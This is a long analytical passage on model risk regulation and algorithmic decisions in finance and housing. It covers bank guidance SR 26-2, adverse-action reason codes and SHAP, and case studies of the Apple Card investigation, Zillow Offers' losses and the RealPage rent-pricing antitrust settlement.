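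The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but in a footnote they keep the power to act when poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that no independent reviewer checked the loan model therefore can't criticize the bank for that alone. The examiner also has to show that the lack of review led to a breach or to such practices, which is easier once the bank has lost money.

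Some of the deleted detail was useful for credit. Orrick lists the analysis of overrides, cases in which staff lend or refuse against the model's result, among the deleted topics. A pattern of overrides can mean that the model is bad or that staff are favouring some applicants. The old text also discussed checking that the code carries out the intended calculation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

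Knight's order router followed fixed rules, so under the narrower definition of a model, a similar program at a bank would fall outside SR 26-2, however much money it could lose.

Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes the large language models behind most AI agents. The agencies left out both generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls through their general risk management.

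### The dispute over flexibility

Banks had asked for some of these changes. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) urged the government to promote a risk-based approach that would make it easier to adopt AI in financial services. When the new text appeared, the head of the American Bankers Association thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

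Critics complained that examiners had turned broad guidance into a checklist. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, said supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) also argued that small banks, which lack the resources of large ones, need room to adopt new tools, and that supervisors should concentrate on the problems that make banks fail. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate every model each year.

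A second opinion column, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues on more technical grounds that a test before deployment cannot cover what a language model will later do, because vendors update the models continually and staff apply them to tasks that the developers never considered. The column also warns that a bank that spends months validating a tool for finding security flaws is exposed to attackers who skip validation.

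That argument is persuasive for cybersecurity but much less so for lending. Whatever technology a bank uses, a loan decision is a yes or a no, and two years later the borrower has paid or hasn't. If the hypothetical bank replaced its score with a language model that read whole applications, its reviewers could still build the same table of predicted and actual defaults. They could also keep one version of the model fixed during a test. Excluding the technology from the guidance therefore exempts a use that the old review methods could have handled reasonably well.

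Critics of the change mostly object to the gap it left. The column on unanswered questions accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models, but argues that the agencies should have replaced it for those systems. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner and an independent validator. When each agent's output feeds the next, a mistake can pass through the whole process with no one clearly responsible for it. The column also warns banks against treating the exclusion as permission, because examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents.

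Federal regulators had begun to ask banks about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, an umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

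Politicians also objected. State attorneys general pressed Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee attacked a wider set of policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

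In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems they had just excluded. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned on 9 July. The agencies had made a similar request in 2021, asking how financial institutions used AI, how they governed and controlled it, and what difficulties they met, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021).

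On 4 November the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework follows an executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", and it lists credit decisions among the uses it covers. Examiners can consider what the bank permits a system to do, what happens if it fails, who monitors it, how the bank would recover and what evidence shows that the controls work. The OCC bases the level of risk on consequences and autonomy instead of technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

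I cannot see how to reconcile that example with SR 26-2, which excludes the simple agent because it follows fixed rules and the advanced model because it is generative.

The framework is also only an aid to judgement. It sets no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

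CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent, and Britain is a good example. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk management (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024. They cover fewer banks, only those with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. But they define a model more broadly, including mathematical methods and outputs that aren't numbers, and the PRA also wants banks to consider applying the principles to important rule-based systems. They don't exclude generative AI. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework and assess itself against the principles every year. A British bank that let a language model decide on loans would normally have to list it, rank its risk and validate it alongside the older scores.

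### The applicant's right to reasons

All of this work stays inside the bank, where applicants can't see it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gives applicants their own protection. It bans discrimination by sex, race, marital status and several other characteristics, and it requires a lender that refuses an application to notify the applicant, generally within 30 days. The lender must either give the specific reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them.

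Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be those that actually affected the decision, and if the lender used a scoring system, they must relate only to factors that the system scored. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it hurt the application.

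The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender can't excuse itself by arguing that its algorithm is too complicated to explain. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders shouldn't tick the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form if the real reason is something else. For instance, a lender shouldn't give "insufficient income" as the reason if its model lowered an applicant's score because of where they shop.

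The Bureau has since changed direction. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. In November 2025 it proposed removing the disparate impact test from Regulation B, under which a lender can break the law by using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without good justification. Neither step removes the duty to give reasons. Circulars only interpret the law, and the November proposal didn't change the section on reasons. Congress wrote the duty into the Act, so only Congress can repeal it, and applicants can sue lenders when the Bureau doesn't enforce it.

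The duty also applies whatever technology the lender uses. SR 26-2 doesn't cover a bank's use of a language model to decide on loans, but the bank still has to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down.

### From a score to a list of reasons

Suppose the invented bank's model has only three inputs and computes

score = 700 − (2 × percentage of card limits in use) − (40 × missed payments in two years) + (5 × years of credit history)

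An applicant has used 80 per cent of their credit card limits, has missed one payment and has three years of credit history. Their score is 700 − 160 − 40 + 15 = 515, and the bank refuses the loan.

To rank the reasons, the bank has to compare the applicant with other applicants. The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable comparisons, one with the average of applicants who only just passed and the other with the average of all applicants. In this example, those who only just passed use 50 per cent of their limits on average, with no missed payments and eight years of history, which gives a score of 640. Applicants as a whole use 40 per cent, with half a missed payment and 12 years of history, which gives 660. The applicant's lost points under each comparison are as follows.

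| Input | Points lost against people who just passed | Points lost against all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Card limits in use | 60 | 80 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 20 |
| Years of credit history | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 125 | 145 |

Heavy card use is the first reason under either comparison, but the second changes from the missed payment to the short history. The bank could list all the inputs if there were only three, but with 300 inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison determines which ones the applicant is told about.

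The list also gives little idea of what would help. To reach 640 by paying down cards alone, this applicant would have to cut their balances from 80 to 17.5 per cent of their credit limits. Without the missed payment, the score would still be only 555. The law does not require the letter to include either fact.

### Why the reasons can change when the decision doesn't

Inputs that move together make the ranking less stable. Suppose the analysts add total card debt to the model, scaled so that it moves in exact step with the percentage of limits in use. The data can't determine how to split the weight between the two, so the fitting process could put it all on one or divide it, and every applicant would get the same score either way. If it divides the weight equally, each input accounts for 30 of the 60 points in the first column of the table. The missed payment, at 40, then becomes the main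 reason for the refusal, although the applicant's finances and score haven't changed.

Real inputs are rarely exact copies of each other, but many in a credit report are nearly so, and refitting the model to a slightly different set of borrowers can shift weight among them. A bank can reduce this problem by adding up related inputs before ranking them, but someone has to choose which inputs to group, and that choice also affects the ranking.

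Complex models add a further difficulty because the effect of one input can depend on another. For example, a model might deduct 100 points only from people who have both heavy card use and a missed payment. Fixing either problem would restore all 100 points, so it makes little sense to assign each one a share of the deduction.

Attribution methods still assign each input a share of the change in score. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the best-known method, SHAP, in 2017. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among players. SHAP starts from a reference applicant, switches the inputs one by one to the real applicant's values and records how the score changes at each step. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order. In the example, whichever of the two inputs switches second triggers the whole deduction. Each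 comes second in half of the orders, so SHAP attributes 50 points of the deduction to each.

That division is fair, but it is a convention, and other conventions give different results. The number of possible orders rises from six for three inputs to more than two quintillion for 20, so for many models the software has to estimate the average from a sample. The choice of reference applicant matters as much as it did in the table. Switching inputs one at a time can also produce combinations that no real applicant could have, such as an age of 22 and 25 years of credit history, and the model's score for these may mean nothing.

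Some versions avoid such people by allowing only combinations of inputs that are plausible in the data. They can then count an input as a reason for refusal even though the model doesn't use it, because it is correlated with one the model does use. A bank that copied the result into a refusal letter would be citing a factor that its system never scored, contrary to the commentary on Regulation B.

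In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagree about which inputs matter most, and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. A bank can at least choose one method and one reference group in advance and record both with each decision. That stops it from picking the most convenient reasons after the decision and lets a reviewer reproduce the letter. A simpler model with fewer overlapping inputs helps more, if it predicts nearly as well.

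### The Apple Card investigation

Apple launched a credit card in the United States in August 2019. The bank Goldman Sachs decided on applications and set credit limits. In November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, reported that his limit was ten times his wife's. Hansson wrote that customer service staff could only blame the algorithm.

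New York's Department of Financial Services reported in March 2021 that it had analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. Many complainants had assumed that spouses who shared their finances would get the same terms, but lenders can assess each person's own record. For example, a wife who had only been an authorised user of her husband's cards could have a much thinner credit history than his.

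When the department asked about individual complaints, Goldman could identify what had led to each decision, such as income, debt or missed payments, so the decisions were reviewable. The department still criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had led customers to suspect discrimination that the investigators didn't find. Customers who thought their limit was too low also had to wait six months before they could appeal.

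The legal right to reasons was little help to people in this position. It covers refusals, including a refusal to lend roughly the amount requested, but people applying for a credit card usually don't request a particular limit. A lender that approves them for a very small one may therefore owe them no explanation. The finding on discrimination is also limited, because comparing women with men who have similar incomes and credit histories can't detect unfairness in how those incomes and histories arose. The department itself pointed to wider inequalities in access to credit.

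Goldman dropped the six-month wait. In April 2021, a month after the report, Apple announced that two people would be able to co-own an account and combine their credit limits.

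## Zillow's house-buying algorithm in 2021

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. From 2018 it also bought homes, using software to forecast what each would sell for a few months later. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers. It had paid more for thousands of homes than it now expected to get for them, with losses of more than half a billion dollars.

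The fault could lie in the forecasts, the mix of owners who accepted the offers, or how fast Zillow bought houses, and the public evidence only partly distinguishes between these explanations. Nothing malfunctioned in the way Knight's order router had.

### From forecast to resale

An owner who wanted to sell gave Zillow the details of the home and received a cash offer. If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the home, did light repairs and listed it for sale. Firms that do this are called instant buyers, or iBuyers, and Zillow's main rivals were Opendoor and Offerpad. iBuyers appeal to sellers because they buy quickly. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that an ordinary sale in the five markets it studied took 91 days on average from listing.

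The data cover more than 6,000 purchases and sales by instant buyers between 2013 and 2018. The firms paid 3.6 per cent less than other buyers for similar homes in the same area, or about $9,000 less on a typical home. They also charged the seller a slightly higher fee than an estate agent would. They resold about half their homes within three months and three quarters within six, for about 5 per cent more than they had paid. Repairs, interest, selling costs and the upkeep of an empty house reduced that margin. The business therefore depended on forecasting prices several months ahead to within a few per cent.

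### The purchases of summer 2021

American house prices had risen unusually fast since the middle of 2020. They kept rising in the autumn of 2021, but more slowly.

Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021. In the third quarter, it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). That left it with about 9,800 homes, roughly three times as many as in June, and contracts to buy another 8,200, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by RISMedia (2021). At its third-quarter sales pace, Zillow would have needed almost ten months to sell the homes it owned and about 18 months to sell those under contract as well.

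On 17 October, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would make no new offers for the rest of the year. The company blamed a labour shortage, but it soon became clear that Zillow had overpaid for homes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The company announced the next day that it would close its house-buying business.

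In its results for the quarter, Zillow (2021) cut the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than its current estimates of their selling prices. The cut averaged about $31,400 across all 9,680 purchases, or 8 per cent of the $387,000 average price of the homes Zillow sold that quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had contracted to buy but not yet bought, so pausing new offers could not prevent that loss.

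The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the quarter. Zillow planned to cut 25% of its workforce, or about 2,000 jobs.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, explained that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company also told shareholders that Zillow Offers could make steady profits only at large scale, which would require too much capital and make earnings too volatile, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

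### How an accurate forecast can lose money

Suppose half the homes in a suburb are worth $290,000 and half are worth $310,000. The cheaper ones have damp cellars, which do not appear in any database, so an algorithm values every home at $300,000 and offers that amount. The owners know about their cellars, so only those with damp ones accept, and the buyer loses $10,000 on each purchase.

The algorithm's average error across all the homes is zero, so someone who tested it on a random sample of past sales would find no bias. Yet it overvalues every home that the firm buys. Economists call this adverse selection, which means that the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those on whom the other side loses money.

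Cutting the offer to $295,000 halves the buyer's loss. At $290,000 the buyer breaks even, and the owners of damp homes no longer gain by accepting.

An instant buyer can still make money if some owners of good homes are in a hurry to sell. Suppose the suburb has 100 homes of each kind, the firm offers $294,000, and 40 owners of good homes accept because they are moving for a job. The firm buys 140 homes worth $295,700 on average and makes about $1,700 on each, before costs. If homes then start to sell so quickly through estate agents that only ten of those 40 owners accept, the average value of the homes the firm buys falls to about $291,800. It loses about $2,200 a home, even though its forecast and the houses haven't changed.

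### What went wrong at Zillow

Buchak and colleagues found several signs that instant buyers face adverse selection. Basic facts about a home, its postcode and the date explained over 80 per cent of the variation in prices in sales involving an instant buyer, against 68 per cent in other sales. The difference suggests that ordinary buyers and sellers also consider things an algorithm tends to miss, such as a view or a neglected house next door. Instant buyers avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to price from such data, and they earned their lowest returns on hard-to-price homes.

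The economists then built a model of the housing market and used it to simulate homes selling in about 30 days instead of 90. In the simulation, the instant buyers' market share fell almost to zero, and about 80 per cent of the homes that had looked good to them turned out to be bad. The real market was moving in that direction. In June 2021, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67 per cent of US metropolitan areas, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The economists argue that instant buyers should have shrunk in those conditions, but they do not speculate about why Zillow expanded.

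This is a good reason to expect losses, but it does not measure them. The data end in 2018, before most of Zillow's purchases, and the paper applied its model to Zillow after the company's house-buying business had failed. Opendoor's results also fit the argument poorly. It bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter of 2021, over 50% more than Zillow, in the same fast market, and its net loss for the quarter was $57 million.

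A second possible cause is drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model has learned from the spring's sales that prices rise 1.5 per cent a month. It forecasts that a home worth $400,000 today will sell for about $424,500 in four months, so a firm that wants a 5 per cent margin pays about $404,300. If prices then rise by only 0.5 per cent a month, the home sells for about $408,100. That leaves less than $4,000 to cover repairs, interest and selling costs, so the firm loses money even though prices rose.

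Barton's explanation fits drift well. He also told investors that the forecasts had been wrong in both directions at different times. Adverse selection alone would not produce that pattern, because it only makes the purchased homes worth less than expected. Ali Wolf, chief economist of the housing data firm Zonda, said more broadly that "COVID broke our models" in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. But Opendoor had to forecast the same market, so drift doesn't explain why Zillow did so much worse.

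Managers may also have raised offers. Shareholders who sued Zillow in federal court alleged that it had added to the algorithm's prices to buy more homes and catch up with Opendoor, under an internal programme called Project Ketchup. Zillow blamed forecasting in its announcement. The alleged increases would help explain why purchases rose so sharply in one quarter, but an algorithm whose prices had drifted too high would have had the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, a reviewer would need to compare records of the algorithm's price and the final offer for every home. US regulators dropped this analysis of overrides from their guidance to banks in 2026.

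A target for purchases would also have created the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described with employee bonuses. A manager can count purchases on the day they are made, but the profit on a home takes months to appear.

The evidence is strongest for limited renovation capacity, because Zillow reported it in its results. The division's revenue was $1.2 billion, against a forecast of about $1.45 billion, mainly because Zillow could not renovate and resell homes fast enough, which pushed some sales into the fourth quarter. The backlog left Zillow holding more homes for longer when price growth slowed, and its price forecasts had to cover more months than planned. A backlog alone does not make a home worth less than its buyer paid, and the delay might even have been profitable if prices had kept rising quickly.

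The most plausible explanation is that Zillow offered too much for homes in a slowing market, whether because of its algorithm or its managers, and bought far more homes at those prices than it could resell. Adverse selection probably made the losses worse, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

### Opendoor and Offerpad up to 2026

Zillow's rivals Opendoor and Offerpad both survived 2021, and Offerpad made a small profit. When mortgage rates rose sharply in 2022, Opendoor lost $928 million in a single quarter, mostly from writing down the value of its homes. Its good results in 2021 had depended partly on selling before the market turned.

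Opendoor then bought fewer homes, with 1,169 purchases in the third quarter of 2025 compared with 3,504 a year earlier, according to its *Q3 2025 Open House*. A new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, reversed that policy. The figures below come from Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes held at the end | On the market over 120 days | Net loss |
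|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 3,139 | 51% | $90 million |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 2,867 | 33% | $1,096 million |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 3,420 | 10% | $173 million |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 5,459 | 9% | $162 million |
| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | about 7,600 | 18% | $218 million |

Most of Opendoor's loss at the end of 2025 came from retiring debt rather than from houses. In August 2026 the company said it was on a clear path to profit even without a recovery in the housing market, by its preferred measure, which leaves out some costs. Three months later it admitted that it was behind that goal and cited a slower housing market. It also wrote down its homes by $53 million, or about $7,000 per home it held. That is far below Zillow's $31,400, but Opendoor had again bought many more homes than it sold. By June, its losses since its founding had reached $5.4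 billion.

"Cash Now, More Later", one of Opendoor's newer products, deals with adverse selection more directly. The seller gets part of the money at once and more after the resale, so an owner who hides a damp cellar bears some of the cost. The company promotes it mainly as a way to risk less of its own capital on each home.

Offerpad is now much smaller and reacted differently to the same market. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $78.1 million, below its forecast of $90 million to $100 million (Johansen, 2026, *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Mortgage rates rose rapidly late in the quarter, and the company responded by buying fewer homes.

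### Signals that could have warned earlier

An instant buyer waits months to learn what a home will sell for, but some useful evidence arrives much sooner.

A firm can see within days what share of owners accept its offers. If it makes 1,000 offers a week and owners normally accept 100, chance alone moves that number by nine or ten in a typical week. A jump to 160 means something has changed. The offers may have become generous compared with what owners could get elsewhere, though a sales team would probably welcome the jump as good news. Both drift and deliberate increases would first appear this way. The cause could also be harmless, such as a rival leaving the area, so a jump is a reason to have people value a sample of the homes by hand before the firm buys more.

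Firms can also learn from owners who refuse their offers, unlike a bank, which can't learn from the applicants it rejects. Many of those owners sell to someone else, often at a publicly available price. In the example of the damp cellars, the refused homes would sell for $10,000 more than the algorithm's estimate and the purchased ones for $10,000 less. Drift would move both groups' prices in the same direction relative to the estimates. Comparing the groups helps to separate causes that look identical in the firm's accounts, although sales prices take weeks or months to become available and some states don't publish them.

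Resale margins are most informative when the firm sorts them by week of purchase. Suppose homes bought in April earn 8 per cent and homes bought in July lose 2 per cent. If 90 of the 100 homes sold in August were bought in April and the other ten in July, the average margin is 7 per cent, and it stays high until most of the April homes are sold. Sorting the sales by week of purchase would already reveal the July loss in August.

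Opendoor publishes some figures of this kind. It reported, for instance, that the homes it bought in October 2025 were selling more than twice as fast as those it bought in October 2024. Early results for a group can mislead because the best-priced homes tend to sell first. The share of homes on the market for over 120 days can also mislead, because a burst of buying adds newly listed homes and so lowers the share even if no older ones sell. Opendoor's share fell to 9 per cent while its purchases were growing fastest, then doubled in the next quarter.

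A limit on inventory works even if nobody reads the signals correctly. Like a trader's position limit, it should count commitments as well as completed purchases. Zillow was selling about 3,000 homes a quarter in mid-2021. If it had trusted its forecasts for no more than six months, it could have capped its total, including homes under contract, at the 6,000 it could sell in that time. The total reached about 18,000. At a loss of roughly $31,000 a home, Zillow would have lost about $190 million under the cap instead of $560 million, and probably less, since it would have bought fewer homes at the summer's highest prices.

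The cap would have been useful later, but it would have been unpopular in the spring of 2021. Homes were selling for more than Zillow had forecast, so each one the company turned away would have looked like a lost profit.

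## RealPage's rent-pricing software and the 2026 judgment

RealPage is a Texas company whose software landlords use to set rents. By its own estimate, it has at least 80 per cent of the US market for commercial software of this kind. According to the US Department of Justice, the software made money for landlords by weakening competition for tenants. The department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. RealPage and the department agreed a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*.

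The settlement ended the Department of Justice's case against RealPage without a trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Much of the public account of how the software worked comes from the complaint, which the department's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) reprints.

### From private leases to a recommended rent

RealPage sold YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). Landlords who used either product agreed to share data from their leases, which RealPage collected every night. The data included the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the length of the lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. Advertisements, by contrast, show only the asking rent for empty flats, and landlords don't advertise renewals.

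The two products priced about 3 million flats, but RealPage drew on data from more than 16 million, because landlords who bought its other software also agreed to share their records. RealPage's staff phoned landlords over 50,000 times a month to ask about rents and vacancies.

AIRM used this information first to train its models. Three or four times a year, RealPage fitted them to millions of past leases and applications to estimate how likely people were to apply for a flat or renew a lease. It then used the same learned parameters for clients across the country.

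Every night, the software also used recent data from individual buildings. For each floor plan, such as a one-bedroom flat, it picked out similar buildings nearby and calculated the range of rents their tenants paid. It compared the number of leases the landlord had signed with its forecast for that date, and recommended changing the rent if the number was too high or too low. If the landlord was on track but competitors' rents had risen, it still recommended an increase to keep the building's place in the range.

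The software calculated the size of the change by estimating how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent. Suppose a landlord has ten one-bedroom flats to let at $1,600, and the software estimates that 13 tenants would take them at that rent and ten would at $1,660. It can recommend $1,660, and the landlord can still expect to fill all ten. Without data from rivals' leases, the landlord would have to guess how many tenants would choose a competitor instead, and might stop at $1,620. RealPage told one landlord that competitors' data could reveal days when a $50 increase was possible instead of a $10 one.

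New buildings have no rental history, so the software used "surrogate" data from similar properties. Two competing buildings with the same surrogates would get similar demand estimates, and so similar rents. One of the country's largest landlords used surrogates at over 80 per cent of its properties.

Finally, the software turned the rent for a floor plan into prices for individual flats and lease lengths. If many flats were due to fall vacant in a year, it raised the price of a 12-month lease to push tenants towards 11 or 13 months. It also counted competitors' expiring leases if the landlord used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended. The software made this adjustment after the landlord had accepted or rejected the main recommendation, so a landlord who used the setting but rejected every such recommendation would still have charged rents that reflected rivals' private data.

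### Automatic acceptance and guardrails

Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rents, keep the previous day's or enter different ones. The manager could accept all the recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, with a written business reason for each. A RealPage adviser read the reasons and could raise a disagreement with the manager's boss.

Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations within limits, which RealPage set by default at 3 per cent a day and 8 per cent a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to switch this feature on with limits of zero, so that it accepted no changes. The advisers could then try to widen the limits.

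The complaint also describes "guardrails", rules that overrode the model's ordinary result. The software would not recommend a price below the lowest rent in the range from nearby buildings (a hard floor), but it could exceed the highest (a soft ceiling). If the range was $1,500 to $2,000 and the model calculated $1,440, the software recommended $1,500, but if the model calculated $2,080, it recommended $2,080. Because the guardrails raised low results but didn't reduce high ones, errors in the two directions didn't cancel out. If every landlord in a neighbourhood followed the recommendations, the minimum rent could rise but not fall.

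Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. Some of these rules might look reasonable if only one landlord used them, but the department objected that competing landlords all adopted them, knowing that others had too, and so aligned their prices. It cited a RealPage executive who said landlords would "likely move in unison versus against each other" if enough of them used the software.

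The figures on how closely landlords followed the software are harder to interpret. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1 per cent of it, and by that measure landlords accepted 40 to 50 per cent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. More than 85 per cent of final rents were within 5 per cent of the recommendation. The department treated this as evidence of strong influence, but rents seldom change much from one day to the next, so a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often have been within 5 per cent as well.

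### RealPage's reply and the evidence on rents

RealPage did not admit wrongdoing and paid no penalty to the department. It said the settlement formalised changes it had already made or planned. Its lawyer told ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation had prompted the first tenants' lawsuits, that RealPage's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects".

In a 2024 working paper, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that American apartment buildings with pricing software cut rents faster than others when demand was weak. But they also tested whether rents better fitted a model in which each landlord maximised its own profit or one in which the software's users maximised their joint profit. The joint model fitted better, and they estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. The White House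 Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at $70 in December 2024. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition, which nobody can observe, and the gap between them is a reasonable indication of the uncertainty.

### The judgment as a specification for a pricing system

Parts of the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) read like a technical specification. After receiving eight public comments, the department still supported the proposal in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). The proposal's main rules for the software follow.

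| Part of the system | Rule |
|---|---|
| Live pricing | No private data from other owners' properties, with narrow exceptions |
| Age of training data | At least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Rents in training data | Only in the model that predicts renewals after the landlord has made an offer |
| Geography | Nothing finer than a state in the three existing models, or than the nation in any others |
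| Automatic acceptance | Each user must set the limits |
| Limits on daily changes | The same percentage up and down, chosen by the user |
| Floor and ceiling | Users can let rents go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| Overrides | RealPage can't prevent, discourage or impede them, or reward acceptance |

The judgment separates training from live use because private data can affect a rent through either route. If the building across the street expects 20 vacancies next month, its forecast could directly change tonight's recommendation. That building's leases from two years ago can only help the model learn general patterns, such as how often tenants renew after a 5 per cent increase. The judgment therefore bans private data almost completely in live use and permits it in training with restrictions.

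The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the choice of ages. The most common American lease lasts twelve months, and only about 7 per cent of leases are longer. The parties also needed a rule that RealPage could apply to an old copy of a database without checking every tenancy, so leases in a copy at least 16 months old don't count as active.

The geographic limit should stop a model from learning, for example, that tenants in one district of Charlotte will tolerate larger rent increases than those in another. The department reasoned that states tend to be larger than the local markets in its complaint. But all of Rhode Island is within the Providence metropolitan area, so a model that learned about the state would still be learning about a single housing market.

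RealPage can still use another owner's private data for a new building, but only if the building's landlord has no comparable building, the new building has less than two years of history, and the data comes from a different metropolitan area. RealPage can't use the same data for competing buildings. This exception lets small landlords use the software without giving neighbours a common estimate of demand.

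Under the symmetry rule, if the landlord in the earlier example lets recommendations exceed the $2,000 ceiling by 4 per cent, to $2,080, the software must also let them fall 4 per cent below the $1,500 floor, to $1,440. RealPage must also stop reducing the number of flats a landlord aims to let, because a lower target makes a higher rent look right.

RealPage had 180 days to make most of these changes and to retrain its models where necessary. The department chooses a monitor, whom RealPage pays, to then check the system for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The monitor can interview staff and inspect the code, a plain-language description of its steps, and documents showing how RealPage trains the models and how they set prices. RealPage's general counsel must certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can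 end it after four.

This gives the monitor much better access than most deployers have to software they rent. But the monitor has stronger powers to examine how the system works than to examine what it did on a particular night. The records the judgment requires RealPage to keep do not explicitly include a log of each night's inputs and recommendations, although the monitor could ask for one. The judgment lets landlords record their reasons for overriding a price, which would help a reviewer, but bars RealPage from using the paperwork to discourage overrides.

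The monitor reports to the department at least once a year, and the reports are confidential except in legal proceedings. The system could score well for investigators under IEEE's draft transparency standard and still score close to zero for tenants. The first report is due six months after the department approves the monitor's work plan, so even a monitor appointed in May 2026 would probably not have had to submit one before the end of the year.

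### Gaps in the judgment

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that favours stronger competition enforcement, raised two doubts about the rules on data, one of which is that the definition of another owner's data is ambiguous. The rules could stop RealPage from using any other landlord's private data to price a building, or only data from landlords who don't use the pricing software. On the second reading, RealPage could continue to pool data from all the landlords who do use it, which would leave most of the alleged problem in place.

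The narrower permission is almost certainly intended, because the department's statement describes live recommendations as based on the owner's own private data and public information. The judgment also requires the court to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, even where the wording is unclear. Still, a specification is of little use to an engineer if a judge has to settle which data a program may read.

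The institute also argues that when a landlord types in information collected about rivals, RealPage can use it for both training and live pricing. The judgment's text appears to forbid using it for training, but lets the software use it for the landlord who entered it. In a town with four big landlords, one could telephone the other three, enter their planned rents and get a recommendation based on all of them. The landlords might be breaking the law by exchanging the information, but the software's use of it would comply with the judgment.

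A later settlement with Pinnacle, one of the landlords in the case, is stricter on some of these points. In September 2026, Pinnacle agreed not to use any outside pricing product that uses competitors' sensitive data or combines data from different owners, even if Pinnacle manages the buildings for all of them. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the product's algorithm also can't have been trained on data from outside Pinnacle. RealPage's judgment allows such training after 12 months, so Pinnacle could still be barred from using a version of AIRM that complies with that judgment. To use an outside product, Pinnacle must get a certificate from the vendor or accept a monitor.

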